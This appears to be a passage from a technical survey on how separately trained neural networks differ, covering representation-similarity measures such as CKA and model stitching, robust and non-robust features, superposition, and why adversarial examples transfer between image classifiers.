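High-dimensional input alone does not make accuracy vary much between seeds. Jordan trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 many times with a penalty on large weights. Its test accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points, compared with 0.15 for a neural network, although both had 3,072 input values. The linear classifier's loss has a single minimum, so every run ends with nearly the same weights, whereas a neural network can reach many different solutions.

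*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers weak evidence that input dimension matters. Tables of personal or medical records have far fewer values per example than photographs, and changing the seed made little difference to accuracy on three such datasets, even on shifted data. But the tasks and some of the learning methods also differ from those for images, so input size may not explain the small differences.

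The evidence for correlated cues is more direct. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can substitute for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, choosing different variants from each correlated group. The predictors had similar accuracy for new British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for people classified as non-British. Performance in one population was only weakly related to performance in the other (rank correlation 0.135). Because the researchers chose the variants themselves, the choice among correlated cues clearly caused the variation.

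How much networks differ depends on training choices as well as the number of images. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 either with 80% of the images removed or without *data augmentation*, the random shifts, mirror images and masked patches that vary each image during training. Both changes reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with fewer images. The subject of the images also affects which features a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s with the same basic training depended most on shape for everyday photographs, on colour for medical images and on texture for aerial and satellite images.

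High dimension probably contributes indirectly to these differences. A detailed photograph can show an object's outline, surface, colour and background, and several of these may predict the label. But adding pixels doesn't necessarily add cues, and a small picture can contain more than one. The measured differences depend more clearly on which cues occur together in the training data and how easily a given architecture and training method can use each one.

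## Comparing the internal representations of different networks

In most of the tests with altered pictures, researchers inferred a network's features from the labels it assigned. They can also compare the activations inside two networks directly. They show both networks the same images and record each network's activations in a table, with one row per image and one column per unit in the chosen layer. If the two tables match, the networks have the same internal representation of those images.

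Two networks' tables of unit responses can match in several senses. In the strictest, every unit in one network has a partner in the other that responds to the same images. In a weaker sense, one table is a rotated copy of the other, so the distances between images are the same even though individual units differ. Two layers may also count as the same if one can replace the other without making the network less accurate.

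### Matching single units

The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues therefore looked for the ordering that best aligned two networks. They trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one copy, the team searched the same layer of another copy for the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

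Some units had nearly perfect partners, but 17% of the units in the first convolutional layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same matches.

A unit without a partner may still compute something that the other network represents. One network might use six units to describe how faces vary while the other uses five, in different combinations. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 of the other network's 256 units predicted a unit almost as well as all 256 did. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the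 penalty. The team could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting procedure had failed.

### Similarity up to rotation

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a score that ignores rotations, linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X and Y be the two activation tables after subtracting each column's mean. Then

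CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how much one unit in the first network varies together with one unit in the second. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four images and three features with these values on them:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1), c = (1, −1, −1, 1).

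No two of these features are correlated. One network has two units that compute a and b, and the other has units that compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which is the same table rotated by 45 degrees. No unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so both norms are √32. The four entries of YᵀX are all √8 or −√8, and their squares add up to 32. The CKA is therefore 32/32 = 1, despite the lower correlations between individual units.

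If the first network has a single unit for a and the second has a single unit for b, the only entry of YᵀX is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA is also 0.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change, including stretches and rotations, cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are images. This is a reason for a score to take stretches into account, even though a network's next layer could undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. The researchers also trained ten networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and used several scores to match each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. The match was at the same depth 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with scores based on canonical correlation, an older method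 that largely ignores stretching.

By this measure, separately trained networks have very similar representations. CKA between them approached 1 as their layers became wider, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, although their later layers differed.

But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If one network computes features *a* and *b* and another computes *a* and *c*, they share one of two features and their CKA is 0.5. If *a* is three times as large in both networks, the CKA rises to 0.99, even though each network still has a feature that the other lacks. Final layers that use only *b* in one network and only *c* in the other would still choose the same label for just two of the four images. Kornblith and colleagues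 found that two of their CIFAR-10 networks shared only about 10 of 64 possible directions in the last hidden layer. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and the shared directions accounted for most of the variance.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, point out that common similarity measures often disagree on whether networks that differ only in their starting weights have similar representations. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* describes cases in which CKA gives counterintuitive results. A CKA score is therefore hard to interpret without another kind of evidence.

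### Swapping layers between networks

*Model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's activations. It connects the lower layers of network B, which process the image first, to the upper layers of network A. A small trainable layer s between them, usually linear, translates B's activations into a form that A can use. Training adjusts only this layer. The *stitching penalty* at layer ℓ is

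min over s of L(A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B_≤ℓ) − L(A),

where B_≤ℓ is the first ℓ layers of B, A_>ℓ is the rest of A, and L is the test error.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the penalty to choose between two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each successful network has its own incompatible representation, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, successful networks all learn roughly the same one. Stitching together CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights raised the error by at most 3 percentage points. The penalty was at most 5 points between a network trained on labels and one trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. Networks trained on different subsets of the data were also compatible. Lower layers with random weights gave a large penalty, so the stitching layer was not simply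 learning the task by itself.

CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 for the networks trained with and without labels, and could be 0 for networks with different starting weights. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is more informative because activations that don't matter for the task don't affect it. Suppose a network has two independent units with equal variance, and a copy has the same two units plus 1,000 units of random noise with that variance. With enough images, the CKA between them is √(2/1,002), or 0.04. A stitching layer can give the noise zero weight, so the stitching penalty is zero.

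This tolerance can also hide differences. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the stitch joined layers from very different depths, as long as the layer from B was the later one. They suspect that the stitching layer learns to produce activations that differ from the ones A normally uses but lead to the same labels. A low penalty therefore shows that B's activations contain the information A needs to label ordinary test images, but not that the stitched network and A would respond the same way to an attack.

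### A shared model of reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. Their evidence includes comparisons between vision models and language models, in which a picture and its caption can serve as the same data point. As the models became larger, the two kinds of model represented the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways.

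The measure behind this result uses *nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item, it lists the k most similar items according to each model and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. With 1,000 items and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. The overlap depends only on which items are closest, whereas CKA depends on all the distances. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid of the two, which it attributes to Huh and colleagues. The hybrid computes CKA using only pairs of items that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models.

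Evidence from vision models alone also supports a common core. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures and tasks. The networks appeared very different but represented natural images with a shared set of underlying dimensions. The early layers that Li and colleagues studied fit this description, since individual units differed between networks but small groups of them covered similar patterns.

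Whether better models are more alike depends on the similarity measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that this trend appears only in nearest-neighbour overlap, and that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) also challenges the technical evidence. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarizes it, part of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow.

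CKA can rise with network width even when two networks have nothing in common. If each network has p units that output unrelated random noise, their expected CKA on n images is about p/(n + p). With 1,000 images, this is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,096. In a real network the activations are correlated, so p should be their participation ratio, which can be far smaller than the number of units. Researchers can measure the chance level by shuffling the order of the images in one network's activation table and computing the score again.

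*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises a philosophical objection, the *disjunction problem*. When two things always occur together, a correlation with one cannot show which of them a network represents. This matters in practice for classifiers because the parts of an object usually appear in the same photograph.

### Cat ears, cat tails and inverted images

*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary networks, one with a unit that detects cat ears and the other with a unit that detects cat tails. For two single units, CKA is the square of their correlation. If ears and tails have a correlation of 0.9 across the test photographs, the score is 0.81, even though the networks rely on different parts of the animal.

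Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, separated such features by *representation inversion*. They took a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan. Gradient descent then changed the seed until its activations in the last hidden layer were as close as possible to the target's:

minimise ‖R(x) − R(target)‖, starting from x = seed,

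where R(x) is the list of activations for image x. In the ideal case, inversion through the tail network adds a tail to the toucan. It doesn't add ears, because they would bring the activations no closer to the target's. The inverted picture strongly activates the tail network but not the ear network, so a similarity score based on many such pictures is low.

Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA between networks was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. Much of the similarity on photographs therefore came from features that occur together, and did not mean that the networks used the same features.

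The two linear classifiers from the beginning, with weights (1, −1, 0) and (6, 4, −10), show how networks can agree on natural images but differ on other inputs. Suppose that in every natural image the first two values add up to 1 and the third is 0.5. The first classifier's score is x₁ − x₂ = 2x₁ − 1, and the second's is 6x₁ + 4(1 − x₁) − 5 = 2x₁ − 1. The scores are identical on all natural images, so their CKA is 1 and stitching doesn't reduce accuracy. But changing the third value changes only the second classifier's score, and no comparison that uses only natural images can detect this difference, however many images it uses.

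High input dimension allows many such differences. If a layer has 4,096 units and the input has 150,528 values, there are at least 146,432 directions in which a very small change to the image leaves the layer's activations almost unchanged. Gradient descent changes the seed only along directions to which the network responds, so the rest of the seed tends to remain after inversion. A second network that responds to different directions will then respond mostly to the seed. Trained networks do not necessarily differ in all of the available directions.

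### Images that one network treats as equivalent

Inversion also lets researchers compare networks with people. A *model metamer* is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one in a chosen layer. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could recognise such images.

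*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that the team used more than a dozen visual architectures and asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People could still recognise some metamers made from early layers. Those made from late layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy was close to chance. The same happened with two networks for spoken words. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable than any other change to training that the team tried, but it did not eliminate the gap between people and the networks.

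Every system that reduces 150,528 values to a few thousand has metamers. The important result is that people do not share the networks' metamers. Other networks often don't share them either. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that all the networks it tested as observers had difficulty recognising late-layer metamers from an ordinarily trained network.

These noise-like pictures are only some of the images that a network treats as equivalent. The same paper also searched without gradients and found images further from the original. Other networks recognised these much more accurately than gradient-based metamers of the same late layer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers for several networks at once, using one network to guide the search for a few steps and then switching to another. With a suitable procedure, even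 late-layer metamers looked natural and were recognisable. Plausibly, the networks share features that people can see, but each also has its own sensitivities, which a search can exploit only if it doesn't have to satisfy the other networks too.

### Robust networks and similar features

If networks differ because the training data don't fully determine their behaviour, a stricter training requirement should make them more similar. Jones and colleagues repeated their comparison using adversarially trained networks. As a network became more robust, it became more similar to networks of other architectures on inverted images. They concluded that robust training strongly constrains the functions that different architectures can learn. The resulting idea, which Jones calls a modified universality hypothesis, is that different architectures converge on similar features when there are enough constraints.

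Robust networks also became more similar to non-robust ones, but the overlap was asymmetric. This could happen if a non-robust network uses many of a robust network's features, along with fragile ones of its own. It would then respond to the robust network's inverted images, but the robust network would not respond to much of what the non-robust network adds.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed a similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) and found the same trend on CIFAR-10. They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older convolutional design) with two random seeds each. The ResNets had much in common after ordinary training, but adversarial training made all the architectures insensitive to many of the same changes to an image. Adversarial training also made a network trained on CIFAR-10 more similar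 in every layer to one trained on CIFAR-100.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested how far the hypothesis extends. It used CKA and three other measures, including one based on nearest neighbours, to compare networks trained on ImageNet, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10. The training attacks had L2 sizes of up to 3 for the two ImageNet datasets and up to 1 for CIFAR-10. On a 224-by-224 image, an L2 size of 3 equals changing every value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness steps.

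On inverted images, robust networks were more alike on all three datasets. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, all four measures also rose with robustness, so the result did not depend on CKA. But on ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the nearest-neighbour measure was significantly related to robustness. The ImageNet networks came from a public collection, while Klabunde and colleagues trained most of the others, so differences in training may have contributed to the different results.

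More robust networks also agreed less often on the labels of ordinary images, even where their representations were more alike. For the most robust ImageNet networks, the three similarity measures that use the whole set of images were higher for images on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. The nearest-neighbour measure differed between the two groups by less than one neighbour out of ten. Differences in the last hidden layer therefore did not explain the disagreement.

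Klabunde and colleagues then replaced each network's final classification layer with a new linear one and trained only that layer. The new classifiers were less accurate and less robust, which would normally make them disagree more. Most pairs nevertheless agreed more often than the original networks did, and the exceptions all included a weak ResNet-18. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the final layers, which can use similar representations differently.

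### How robustness could remove freedom

A linear classifier illustrates why adversarial training would make networks more alike. An attack of L2 size ε can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The weights (1, −1, 0) have length 1.41, and (6, 4, −10) have length 12.33. Both give image A a score of 0.8. An attack of size 0.1 can lower the first score to 0.66, which is still correct, but it can lower the second to −0.43, misclassifying the image.

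Any free component makes the weights longer in the same way, and so makes the classifier easier to attack. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the free component towards zero, whatever its random starting value. As a result, two classifiers that would have kept different free components after ordinary training end up with almost the same weights after adversarial training.

The effect is weaker in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example. Increasing the training set from one image to the 27 needed for robustness raises the cosine similarity between two learners' weights from 0.01 to only about 0.21. Robustness requires the weights to be closer to the true pattern, and so to each other, but they still differ substantially.

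Removing the free component is probably only part of the reason that adversarial training makes real networks more alike. In the linear example, removing it leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, which suggests that it also removes some features that the data support but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks would then become more alike because they have fewer usable features, even if the data had already determined all the others. The comparisons of robust networks do not separate these two effects.

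Input dimension alone does not predict which networks will be similar. On ordinary images, Klabunde and colleagues found high similarity between networks trained on ImageNet100 and lower similarity between those trained on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 images have far fewer values. If high dimension were the main cause of divergence, the CIFAR-10 networks should be more alike. The datasets also differ in their subjects and number of classes, so this is not a controlled test of image size.

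## Training on patterns people cannot see, and attacks that transfer

Adversarial training may remove features that the data support but that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain such features. They trained some networks on images with most of these features removed, and others on images in which little else predicted the correct label. Their results also bear on *transfer*, in which an adversarial example made for one classifier also fools another. It is not obvious why this happens if separately trained classifiers learn different things.

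### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The definitions are simplest for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution. It is *ρ-useful*, for a positive number ρ, if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for a positive γ, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

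E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose a faint fixed pattern of lighter and darker values distinguishes two classes of images, and each image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern shifts each value by 0.002 in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other. Everything else in the image acts as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value. The shift is half a brightness step, so nobody could see it. But adding up all the values, with signs that follow the pattern, gives an average of 0.002 × 150,528 = 301 for one class and −301 for the other. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √150,528 = 97, so the sign of the sum gives the correct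 class for 99.9% of images. With three values instead of 150,528, it would be correct for only 50.6%.

After scaling, this feature has a usefulness of 0.95. An attacker who changes every value by 0.004, about one brightness step, moves the sum by 602 and changes the usefulness to −0.95. More training images would not help, because the weights are already exactly right. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, by contrast, the classifier was vulnerable because a small sample had left errors in its weights.

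Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature, because it lowers the loss like any other. Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does instead for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. If the values vary independently, the most accurate linear classifier gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance σ². Robust training, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, replaces σ² with

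σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the permitted attack grows.

In an example image with two values, one has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the other has mean ±0.1 and variance 0.001. The ordinary weights, 1 and 100, classify 99.95% of images correctly without an attack, but only 0.3% under an attack of L2 size 0.2. With λ = 10, the robust weights are 0.84 and 0.90, and they classify 87% correctly without the attack and 79% with it. Robust training removes most of the second value's contribution, even though that value is the more informative of the two.

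### Filtering the training images through a robust network

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues filtered them using a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and used representation inversion to change it until it produced nearly the same activations as the first. They gave the new image the first image's label. The features that the robust network used then matched the label, while the rest came mostly from the random starting image and were unrelated to the label.

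As a control, the team made a second set using an ordinary network as the filter. They trained new networks on each set without attacks and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks had L2 sizes of 0.25 and 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about one or two brightness steps.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
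| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Filtering the training images through the robust network raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, with no change to the training method. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features its training images contain. But the new network was still much less robust than the one used as the filter. Its accuracy under the smaller attack rose to 62.5% on test images filtered in the same way, so part of the shortfall came from the difference between filtered and ordinary images.

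Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They rebuilt the filtered set and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. The network's accuracy was 12.4% under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 allowed to each value. When they used filtered images to train networks by methods that do not need labels, robust accuracy fell as low as 0.2%. Removing fragile features from the images reduces vulnerability but does not replace adversarial training.

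### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left the photographs almost intact and changed the labels. For each training image, they chose a target class and found a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then added the perturbed image to a new training set, with the target class as its label. A picture that still looked like a cat, for example, could be labeled "deer".

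One version of the training set used random target classes. In the other, every class took the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all deer were labelled "dog". The team trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds.

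| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The shifted labels are the stricter test because the visible content of every training image predicts the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible content would call a real cat a deer and get almost every test photograph wrong. The team also scored the CIFAR-10 network against shifted test labels, and it matched 16.2% of them. The network had mostly learned from the perturbations, even though the visible content predicted the training labels perfectly.

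If the attack had added to the cats only chance patterns that the first network had fitted in its small sample of 50,000 training images, a second network would have learned those patterns as signs of a deer. New photographs of deer would not contain them, so accuracy should have stayed near 10%.

The linear classifier with weights (6, 4, −10) shows how such a failure could happen. Its free component, 5 × (1, 1, −2), accounts for 150/152, or 98.7%, of the squared length of the weights, so the most efficient attack moves an image almost entirely in that direction. A second learner could use this movement to predict the new labels, but natural images in the example do not vary in that direction, so learning this pattern would not help it classify test images.

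The CIFAR-10 networks did much better than that on unperturbed photographs that had not been used to train them or the first network. Patterns that the attack added to images of cats must therefore also occur in real photographs of deer. The first network had learned those patterns from correctly labelled images, and the perturbations passed some of that information on to the new networks. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the network trained with random labels scored 55% and the one trained with shifted labels scored 44%.

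The result with shifted labels reversed when the team used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. A new network trained on these images gave the correct label to only 5.8% of test photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%. The adversarially trained network relies less on fragile features, so a small perturbation that targets it adds few patterns from which another network could learn the correct classes.

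Visible features may still explain some of the accuracy with random labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust cues in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Such cues are a less likely explanation with shifted labels, because much stronger visible features then favour the wrong class.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

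Some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a method for making adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one classifier rather than a property of the data distribution. Ilyas and colleagues report that Nakkiran designed the perturbations not to transfer, and that training on them did not produce a good classifier. They accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

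The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature does not distinguish between these cases. The score from the weights (6, 4, −10) meets it, because the score predicts the label on natural images and a small change can reverse it. But nearly all of the score's fragility comes from the part that the data did not determine. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows useful robust features to combine with useless fragile ones in this way. They cite their training experiment as evidence against this explanation, because a new network would not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from such combinations.

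### Features that only some training methods can use

Li and colleagues argued that a feature should count as truly useful only if several training methods can learn from it. They used ordinary training with labels, diffusion models and two other methods that need only images. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, and *masked image modelling* trains it to fill in hidden patches. After each kind of training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and measured its accuracy.

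Li and colleagues used four methods to train on both kinds of filtered image, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for images filtered through a robust network and 0.31 for images filtered through an ordinary one. Ilyas and colleagues, who trained only with labels, had found little difference between the two kinds. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

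The results show that the fragile features a network picks up depend strongly on its training task, not only on the images. But the patterns may still be present in real photographs even when the ratio is low. The filtered images began as randomly chosen pictures, and the ones made with an ordinary network still mostly look like those pictures. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern when a clear but irrelevant picture covers it. The same would be true of the faint 0.002 pattern, even though it identifies the class almost perfectly.

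### More features than units

Another explanation concerns the way a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions in activation space are not all perpendicular, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Let feature i have activation a_i and a direction v_i of length 1. Measuring feature j from the layer's activations then gives

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j.

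The summed interference from other features usually stays small because an ordinary image activates only a few features at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The target then appears to be present although none of the 200 features has changed much.

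*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work by training networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer in the data led the networks to store more features, and their vulnerability rose too, apart from a dip when they stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored.

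Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned list of features. Activations with less superposition should be easier to rebuild, and the autoencoders did make smaller errors on adversarially trained networks. Projected gradient descent also increased the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. Superposition predicts both results. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network without changing other things, so they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

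In this account, the dimension that matters is the number of units in a layer, not the number of input values. The account may also be compatible with the experiment on wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this theoretical explanation.

### Why one attack can fool several networks

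If non-robust features belong to the data distribution, separately trained networks can learn the same ones, and an attack on those features will transfer. A shortage of data can instead lead learners to pick up different features, which makes attacks transfer poorly. In the Gaussian example, an attack on one learner barely affected the other.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had already found evidence of overlap in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the team looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose combinations all fool a network, forming an *adversarial subspace*, and found that the subspaces of different models overlapped significantly. Unrelated subspaces would overlap very little in a high-dimensional space. If two networks had unrelated subspaces, each with 40 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a direction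 in one would have on average only 40/3,072, or 1.3%, of its squared length in the other.

To test whether shared features cause the overlap, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. Each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test photographs measured how well it could learn the ResNet-50's fragile features. They also trained the same architectures on normal data and attacked them with adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbations. The same pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label.

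Five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could affect both measurements. But Nakkiran's examples fit the same explanation, since a new network trained on perturbations that did not transfer also learned little about real images.

Superposition could also produce transfer, if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using artificial data and small networks whose narrow middle layer forced the classes to share dimensions. They calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the features. The attacks that gradient descent found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated attack, compared with 0 for random directions. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose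 from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

Attacks can transfer poorly even between networks with the same architecture. Li and colleagues found good transfer between three architectures trained with labels, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, but poor transfer between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Yet Bansal and colleagues had stitched together networks trained with and without labels with little loss of accuracy. Networks can therefore hold compatible information about ordinary photographs and still differ in the fragile features that an attack exploits.

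### Attacks on pixels and attacks on activations

Transfer also depends on where the attacker makes the change. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared perturbations of the input with perturbations added directly to a network's internal activations. Their mathematical argument uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an image x into H activations φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w, so its output is w·φ(x). The second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when the weights multiply the activations, so the second network's output is also w·φ(x).

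Any perturbation of the input must then affect both networks equally. But a perturbation δ of the activations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which are equal only under special conditions. If Q swaps two units, for example, an attack that lowers the first unit's activation will lower the activation of a different feature in the second network.

For a random rotation or reflection Q, Gupta and colleagues derived how much of the damage survives. The strongest attack of a given L2 size points along w, and the ratio R of the damage in the second network to the damage in the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/H. Half the time R is negative, which means that the perturbation moves the second network's output in the opposite direction. The typical size of R is about √(2/(πH)), and large values are very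 unlikely:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units. With H = 512, the average size of R is about 0.035, so on average about 3.5% of the effect remains. The chance that 20% or more remains, in either direction, is less than 1 in 13,000.

The team then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. Activation perturbations worked on the networks used in the search but much less well on others, with some exceptions in the first layer. Searching against up to seven networks at once did not help, nor did allowing larger perturbations.

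The pixel result is weak evidence that the networks share invisible features. The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel value ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255, and a change that large is easy to see. The networks may have responded to a visible pattern that all of them had learned.

The failure of activation attacks is also weak evidence that the networks have different features. The two networks in the mathematical argument have the same features up to an invertible linear change, and the attack fails because it uses one network's coordinates in the other. Gupta and colleagues found that activation attacks transferred between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model. These models' activations still had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for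 independently developed models. Some independent pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99, but CKA ignores rotations and so cannot show whether the coordinates match.

### How much two networks need to share

A successful transfer shows that two networks share some weakness, but the shared part can be small. If two linear classifiers have weight vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, an attack along the first classifier's weights lowers the second's score c times as much as the first's. If both classifiers start with the same score for an image, an attack 1/c times as large as the minimum needed to fool the first will fool both.

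Suppose two weight vectors are each the sum of a shared part and an equally long unique part, and all three parts are perpendicular to each other. Then c is 0.5, and an attack has to be twice the minimum size. For two unrelated weight vectors in 150,528 dimensions, c would typically be about 1/388, and the attack would have to be hundreds of times the minimum size.

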